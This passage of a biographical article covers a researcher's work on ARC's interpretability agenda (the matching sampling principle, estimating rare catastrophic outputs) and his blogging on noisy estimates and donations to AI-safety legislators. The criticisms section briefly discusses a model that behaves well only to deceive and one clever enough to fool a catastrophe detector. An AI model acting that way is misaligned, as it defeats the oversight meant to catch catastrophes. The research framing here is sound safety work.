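Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is, they write, that would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and AI models probably contain some.

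### Objections to the conjecture

One reader of Neyman's post objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, as Gödel's speed-up theorem shows, and that some numerical patterns hold for a very long time before they break. The reader argued that it would be a strange coincidence if the two never occurred together. Hilton replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that V only has to distinguish circuits that might have property P from random ones, which need not involve checking proofs.

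The reader answered that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have limits like those Gödel found, and cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the behaviour of many simple programs has no explanation shorter than running them. Hilton replied that ten bits can specify about a thousand programs, so a behaviour with a 1% chance should turn up in about ten of them, and those ten need no explanation. The principle applies only to coincidences that happen much more often than such a count predicts, and for property P the count predicts none.

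This addresses ordinary flukes, but not the whole objection. The count suggests that every circuit with property P has a reason for it, but does not show that the reason always fits into a short advice string.

Another reader asked why a circuit picked at random from all those with property P should have a short explanation. Neyman replied that ARC had tried this with small circuits, and that the reason for the property was obvious. He acknowledged that large circuits might be different, and that ARC's confidence about them rests mostly on Gowers's intuition. The experiments are weak evidence because the conjecture is about how the length of explanations grows with circuit size.

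A third question was about a neural network that does well because it has memorised a compressed table of its training data. The reader asked whether this would count as an explanation, and doubted that it would be much use for safety. Neyman's best guess was that an explanation would be a model of the network's internal activations, and would include regularities the network had learned, such as "Obama" usually following "Barack". He said ARC had not fully worked this out.

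### The matching sampling principle

ARC cares about the conjecture because trained networks also have a surprising property: they predict their training data far better than random networks would. If every such property has a reason, a network's performance should have a full explanation. Neyman writes that a refutation might lead ARC to give up on explaining networks in this sense and change direction. ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as large as the network, but wants an algorithm that can use them.

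Neyman proposed a specific use later in 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a separate catastrophe detector labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers could train the model to make catastrophic outputs less likely, but first they need to estimate how likely those outputs are. Random sampling is impractical for this when the outputs are very rare.

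Knowing the model's structure can make this far easier. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

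The *matching sampling principle* (MSP) is ARC's general claim that a structural estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a network with parameters θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. An estimator G receives θ, c, an advice string π and a tolerance ε, and it must estimate M's average output over x. The principle is that for every kind of network there is a G, and for every θ a π not much longer than θ, such that G meets three requirements:

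- Time: G takes about as long as running M on 1/ε² inputs.
- Accuracy: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
- Method: G is mechanistic.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, G gets as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

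In a first version without the context c, the advice π could contain the correct average, and G could copy it without analyzing the network. Adding c prevents this because π must be fixed first and then help G with a randomly chosen question, and a short string can't contain the answers to all the possible questions.

A mechanistic estimate is deduced from a system's structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that M's average output is 0, but M returns 1 on the first hundred inputs that G tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If the inputs have n bits, a mechanistic estimate must be 100/2^n, because G has no structural reason to expect the same result on the other inputs. If M does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but G has to be given that explanation.

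The case for the MSP again relies on the no-coincidence principle. For example, a simple argument might predict that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, when it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. Several gates may use the same inputs, which the advice can identify. Or only the first ten bits may matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The advice can then specify which bits matter, and G can check every combination. If G has time to check only 512 of them, it will do little better than sampling, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC hopes for a much larger advantage on highly structured systems such as trained networks.

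### Results for random networks

The most developed result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Neyman is not a co-author, but they thank him for work that helped inspire the paper. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu and colleagues choose the weights at random, then estimate each resulting network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

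Their method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution, including means, variances, covariances and relationships among larger groups of variables. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and approximates those of each layer in turn, ending with the mean of the output.

For a network of width n (n neurons in each layer), sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. They prove this for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, as the width grows without limit, and for a squared error of order 1/n² or smaller.

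They also tested the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, and with four they were in some cases over 100 times more efficient. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current code spends most of its running time on steps that hardly affect the count.

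The advantage was especially large for rare events. With a computing budget equal to about 5,700 samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,700. The new algorithm kept its relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

All these guarantees are for random weights, and the networks in the main tests were untrained. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once training has changed the weights. Random networks also leave the role of advice untested, because their weights are the random context c and the advice π is empty. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had reported only partial progress by late 2025, on networks with one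 very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, again for random networks.

### Criticisms of the agenda

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. He explains why in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), which ARC recommends in a notice called *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. ARC's researchers also acknowledge several of the problems, notably Michael Winer in his 2026 overview of ARC's work.

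Neyman and Winer both say that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. This matters for the MSP because random sampling already meets the other two requirements on average, so only the mechanistic requirement makes the principle a bold claim. Neyman answers that ARC's researchers have clear enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. That may be enough to judge a particular algorithm, but nobody can prove or refute the general principle until the word is defined.

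Explanations might also exist without anyone being able to find them. The basic MSP is only the claim that good advice exists. A second version, which Neyman calls "train and explain", adds that an algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, in about as much time as the training takes. If this version is true, training and explaining a network would take roughly twice as much computation as training it alone.

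ARC plans to record each piece of a network's structure as training creates it, because the structure might be impossible to find in the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer writes that if a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. It is unclear how to record the structure during training. According to Winer, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and turning it into advice, and continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

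Matolcsi's main concern was what an explanation should include. Some facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no deeper explanation inside the network, so an explanation has to take them as given. But if it can do that, it might also take "the model behaves well" as given, and fail to detect a model that behaves well only in order to deceive. Matolcsi also thought that an explanation of limited size would require a way to choose which facts to include, and saw none.

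In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they come from outside data. For example, it should be possible to work out, without playing the games, how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances. A single explanation about as large as the network would cover its structure, and the estimator would use its own computing time to handle the remaining details. This position is clearer and easier to test than the one Matolcsi criticised, but also more ambitious. The researcher acknowledged that ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside data to model.

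*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the least developed part of the agenda. It aims to learn why a model's outputs normally look good, then flag any output that looks good for a different reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi remarks that it is always somewhat unclear what counts as a sufficient explanation of a model's behaviour. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. In *Competing with sampling*, however, anomaly detection is ARC's planned defence against a model clever enough to fool the catastrophe detector. Without it, even a perfect solution to the estimation problem would reveal only how often the detector raises an alarm.

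## His public writing on noisy evidence, elections and AI policy

Neyman also writes for a general audience on his blog, *Unexpected Values*, which he says covers subjects including mathematics, philosophy, puzzles, statistics and elections. He ran the pseudorandomness contest there. Many of the posts, like his research, deal with how to make the best estimate of something that can't be observed directly. In October 2025 he began asking readers to donate to politicians who had written AI safety laws, and he supported these appeals with estimates of the same kind.

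### How far to trust a noisy result

In *How much do you believe your results* (2023), Neyman imagines a government programme that runs trials of two thousand health measures to find the best ones to promote. The measures' true quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each trial is unbiased but adds random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. A measure that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, because quality and noise vary equally and so each accounts, on average, for half of a high score.

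An unbiased trial gives measures of quality 4 an average score of 4. But the measures that score 4 can have an average quality below 4, because mediocre measures are far more common than excellent ones and some of them score high by chance. If all the trials are equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best choice, but its quality is probably lower than its score.

Neyman shrinks a score P by multiplying it by the number β that makes βP the best guess of the quality Q. Because the noise is unrelated to quality, the average of Q × P equals the variance of Q, which is 1. It also equals β times the average of P², or β(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. So β = 1/(1 + σ²), and the best guess is half the score when σ is 1 and a tenth of it when σ is 3. A score of 4 with σ = 3 therefore shrinks to 0.4 and ranks below a score of 2 with σ = 1, which shrinks to 1.

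Neyman then supposes that a thousand measures have the more precise trials and another thousand have the noisier ones. Nearly all the highest scores come from the noisy trials, but after shrinking, almost none of those measures belong in the top ten. Precision can even outweigh a real difference in quality. The best of a thousand normal draws usually lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so even if the measures with noisy trials are better by one standard deviation on average, the highest shrunken estimate will be about 2.3 in the precise group and about 2.0 in the noisy group.

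When nobody knows which trials were noisy, a very high score is evidence of a noisy trial and can lower the measure's expected quality. If half the trials have noise of 1 and half have noise of 3, a score of 2 is equally likely to have come from either kind, and the expected quality is 0.60. A score of 4 has only an 8% chance of having come from a precise trial, and the expected quality falls to 0.53. In a more realistic version, where the noise can take any positive value, expected quality is highest at a score of about 2.8 and declines above that.

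This last conclusion depends on the shapes of the distributions. Neyman later cited simulations by a reader, Fabien Roger, in which the conclusion held when extreme values were more common in the noise than in true quality. Another reader pointed to more than 20,000 effects in the Cochrane database of medical trials, where very large effects are common enough that one should shrink small results heavily and very large ones hardly at all.

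In a later comment, Neyman also limited the argument's scope. Some people might use it to dismiss speculative projects in favour of well-tested ones, but he thinks estimates of speculative projects are mostly partial rather than noisy. For example, a trial might show that $5,000 given to an anti-malaria charity saves one child's life. The trial leaves out the suffering of the animals the child will grow up to eat, and any influence the child has on humanity's long-term future. If the best guess about an omitted effect is zero, leaving it out adds no noise to the estimate and so gives no reason to shrink it. Neyman said he had not thought this through and expected good counterarguments. The distinction also doesn't protect against wrong guesses about the effects an estimate includes.

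### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster with very few observations needs a prior even more. If a coin of unknown bias has come up heads in all three of its flips, a forecast of 100% heads is too confident. Laplace's rule assumes that the coin's chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, it gives the chance of heads on the next flip as (h + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 4/5. The usual proofs use calculus, but Neyman found one that doesn't and published it in *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession*.

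For three flips, one picks five random points on a circle and randomly labels two of them Z and P. The fraction of the circle clockwise from Z to P represents the coin's chance of heads. The other three points are the flips, and a flip is heads if it falls in that stretch. If all three do, they divide the stretch into four arcs, and the rest of the circle forms a fifth arc. A new point is equally likely to land in any of the five, so the chance of another head is 4/5. One reader objected that the arcs almost certainly have different lengths. Neyman replied that the observer sees only the flips, so the claim is about the average over all possible arrangements of the points, and on average the arcs are equally long.

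### The value of a vote

Neyman estimated that an extra vote in Pennsylvania, the state most likely to decide the 2024 US presidential election, had a 1-in-3-million chance of changing the result. Readers could easily have concluded that the chance in a swing state was 1 in 100,000 from a blog post that circulated before the election among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. According to the post, fewer than 100,000 votes had decided recent presidential elections.

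He modelled the margin in the deciding state as a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 percentage points. A rough calculation from this model gives a number of that size. About seven million people vote in Pennsylvania, so a standard deviation of 5 points is 350,000 votes, and the probability of an exact tie is about 1 in 880,000. If Pennsylvania has a one-in-three chance of being the deciding state, a single vote there has about a 1 in 2.6 million chance of deciding the election.

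One objection was that recent elections had been closer than this model implies, since three of the previous six had a margin below 1% in the deciding state. Neyman answered that with a standard deviation of 4 points, each election has a 20% chance of being that close, so there is about a 10% chance that at least three in six would be. He did not think that was unlikely enough to reject the model. He took more seriously the idea that politics had changed in 2016, but only two elections supported it.

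A week before the vote the race was still close, and his estimate had risen to about 1 in 1 million. He also put a 60% probability on fewer than 100,000 votes deciding the election, but the number turned out to be about 250,000. A single miss at 60% is little evidence about a forecaster's skill. In *Seven lessons I didn't learn from election day*, he describes doubling his money that day on the prediction market Manifold. He also warned readers against learning too much from one dramatic result. He thought the polls had been quite good, with an error of only about 1 point in Donald Trump's share of the vote.

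### The case for donating to Alex Bores

On 20 October 2025, Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator, announced he was running for Congress in Manhattan. The same day, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman called the campaign one of the best opportunities he had seen to reduce existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). He wrote in a personal capacity and planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000.

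His argument starts from how much government matters. He thinks that the probability of an existential catastrophe would differ by about 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government's decisions about AI are generally wise or unwise. He attributes about 10% of the government's influence to Congress, and guesses that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubles the result, because Bores might go on to hold higher office:

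5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

Neyman acknowledged that this depends on his own views about AI, and set out the steps so readers could use their own numbers. His concerns extend beyond AI systems taking control. In a comment elsewhere, he wrote that he was not confident a world controlled by the US government with the help of advanced AI would be good. In December 2025, he estimated that donations to Bores were about 25 times as valuable as donations to standard AI safety charities, but only about 10 times as valuable for donors who care solely about preventing an AI takeover.

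The assumption that one legislator can improve Congress by 2% is hard to check. Neyman describes several ways it could happen. Congress passes a budget of about $7 trillion each year, and a member whose top priority is AI safety might get $1 billion of it directed there. Bores might be the only member with both expertise in the subject and the determination to pursue it, so colleagues would listen to him when they drafted AI laws. If the political climate changed, he could sponsor a major safety law himself. Neyman gave him a 4% chance of later becoming a senator, and the same chance of a cabinet-level post.

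The evidence about Bores himself is firmer, because he had already got an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, through New York's legislature. The version the legislature passed covered developers that spend more than $100 million on training a model. It required them to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring a hundred people or causing $1 billion in damage. Neyman writes that lobbying by large technology companies would ordinarily have stopped the bill, and that Bores used much of his influence with the legislature's leaders to get a vote on it. The governor signed a weakened version in December 2025.

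One reader doubted that Bores was the right kind of ally. In a social media thread, Bores had presented safety as good for innovation and seemed to want America to win a race to build AI. The reader thought the best hope was a ban on frontier AI development until it could be made safe, and that Bores might oppose a ban more firmly than the average Democrat. This objection matters most to people who think such a ban is achievable, while Neyman's case depends on more modest laws.

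### What a donation buys

Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated that each $85,000 donated on the first day would raise that chance by one percentage point. The seat is safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered. He used a simple model of the candidates' vote shares to estimate a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. He assumed that the campaign could gain a vote for every $300 it spent on advertising. An extra $300,000 would then bring in 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point.

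He divided this by 2.5, to get about $75,000, because a large first-day total makes a campaign look strong and attracts endorsements. Finally, he raised the figure to $85,000 to allow for the possibility that successful fundraising would provoke more spending against Bores.

The $300 figure has the least support. Neyman usually assumes $100 per vote in a primary, and he tripled it because New York is expensive and the race would be well funded. He admitted he had no good source for the $100, which came from his intuitions and from numbers experts mention casually. The multiplier of 2.5 came from conversations with political operatives, who have an interest in making early donations sound urgent, so he chose a value near the low end of what they told him. His 50% confidence interval for the cost of a percentage point ran from $40,000 to $170,000.

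One reader compared the result with the little over $2 million that the median House member raises for an election. The reader put this at about ten times the cost of a one-point gain in Neyman's model and found that ratio reasonable, although at $85,000 per point it is closer to 25. Another reader combined Neyman's two estimates and got a cost of $4 million to $5 million for each reduction of 0.01 percentage points in existential risk, far below the $100 million that the reader had seen described as a good bet. Such a large advantage is a reason for caution. Neyman used rough estimates to compare many ways of giving, and by the argument in his post on noisy results, the top-ranked option is likely to be less good than it looks.

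Donating could also hurt donors' careers, since political donations are public. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was probably rejecting some job applicants for having donated to Democrats. He put the chance that a donation would keep someone from getting a federal job they wanted at 10% for technical researchers and 20% for policy researchers. He multiplied this by the chance that the donor would ever want such a job, and by how much good they would do in it compared with Bores in Congress. He concluded that most technical researchers should donate, that it was a close call for policy researchers, and that people seriously seeking federal jobs should usually refrain. He thought small donations were generally not worth the career risk for people in the field who had no recent record of giving to Democrats.

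In a comment on Neyman's post, Marcus Abramovitch called such worries overblown. He argued that almost nobody looks up donations and that people in politics forgive a great deal, giving the example of J. D. Vance, who became Trump's vice president after calling him an idiot. Another reader replied that Neyman was writing about hiring by the federal government, where somebody might well look up donations. Neyman also apologized for asking people to decide on a $7,000 donation within a day, and advised anyone who felt unable to judge the case for donating to wait, even though later donations would help less.

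### Scott Wiener and the risk of a backlash

Two days later, Neyman recommended a second candidate in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made large developers adopt safety plans and held them liable if they broke the rules and caused a catastrophe. The governor vetoed it, but in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which became law that September. It protects whistleblowers at AI companies and makes developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and tell the truth about those risks. Neyman is a "big fan" of SB 53 but thinks it doesn't go far enough.

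Neyman rated first-day donations to Wiener at 75% of the value of first-day donations to Bores. He was less sure that Wiener would put AI ahead of his other causes, such as housing. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also still held the seat, and Neyman gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she retired and 10% if she ran again. She announced her retirement on 6 November. Neyman later added that he had overlooked a downside of Wiener winning, since he would leave the state senate two years before he had to, but he thought another overlooked effect nearly cancelled this out.

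In the Wiener post, Neyman also addresses the objection that fights over AI laws create organized opposition. Some people argue that SB 1047 did harm by mobilizing the technology industry against safety laws, while others credit it with ideas that survived in later bills, including the RAISE Act. Neyman leans toward the second view but isn't certain. Both of his main candidates were Democrats. He wrote that a Republican who championed AI safety might be an excellent candidate to support, but that he knew of none likely to run in 2026.

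Neyman has also posted a text about SB 53 and the RAISE Act for an anonymous author he trusts. That author claims they are the only US laws designed to protect against catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Neyman's posts about the candidates do not depend on this claim.

### The campaign and its result

The backlash in New York was larger than Neyman had expected. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made Bores its first target. An early report, TechCrunch's *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*, put the fund's spending against him at $1.1 million. Public First Action, which had received $20 million from Anthropic, was spending $450,000 to support him.

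By April 2026, when Neyman published *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on attack advertisements. He thought they had helped Bores by bringing him favourable national coverage, and he raised his estimate of Bores's chances to 30%. He believed the fund's real aim was to make an example of Bores. If Bores lost, the fund could take the credit whether or not it had changed the result, and other politicians would avoid the issue. Acquaintances in Washington told him this was already working. A reader remarked that the strategy relied on professional politicians misjudging what the money had achieved. Neyman agreed, but added that attack advertisements are unpleasant even for a candidate who wins.

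He also lowered his estimate of how much a $3,500 donation would raise Bores's chances of winning, from about 0.04 percentage points in October to a little over 0.01 points, or about five votes, by April. Donations no longer helped the campaign look strong, and each extra dollar achieved less because both Bores and outside groups had spent more than Neyman expected. The closeness of the race partly offset this. He still considered giving to Bores the best donation available, but advised people who valued their time at less than $100 an hour to volunteer instead. He guessed that calling strangers or knocking on doors would win a vote every five to ten hours, and that talking to acquaintances in the district might win one an hour.

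Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. Lasher had the support of most of the local party establishment, and Michael Bloomberg had promised to spend $5 million on his behalf. Neyman had always thought Bores was more likely to lose, so the loss does not show that the donations were a mistake. A win or loss alone can't show whether his estimate of what a dollar achieves was right, because that depends on how many votes the money gained.

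The loss gave Leading the Future the example that Neyman thought it wanted. By then the fund had raised more than $100 million and intervened in nearly 30 races. But Axios judged that the day's primaries had left candidates who favour AI safety regulation far from silenced, and that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters.
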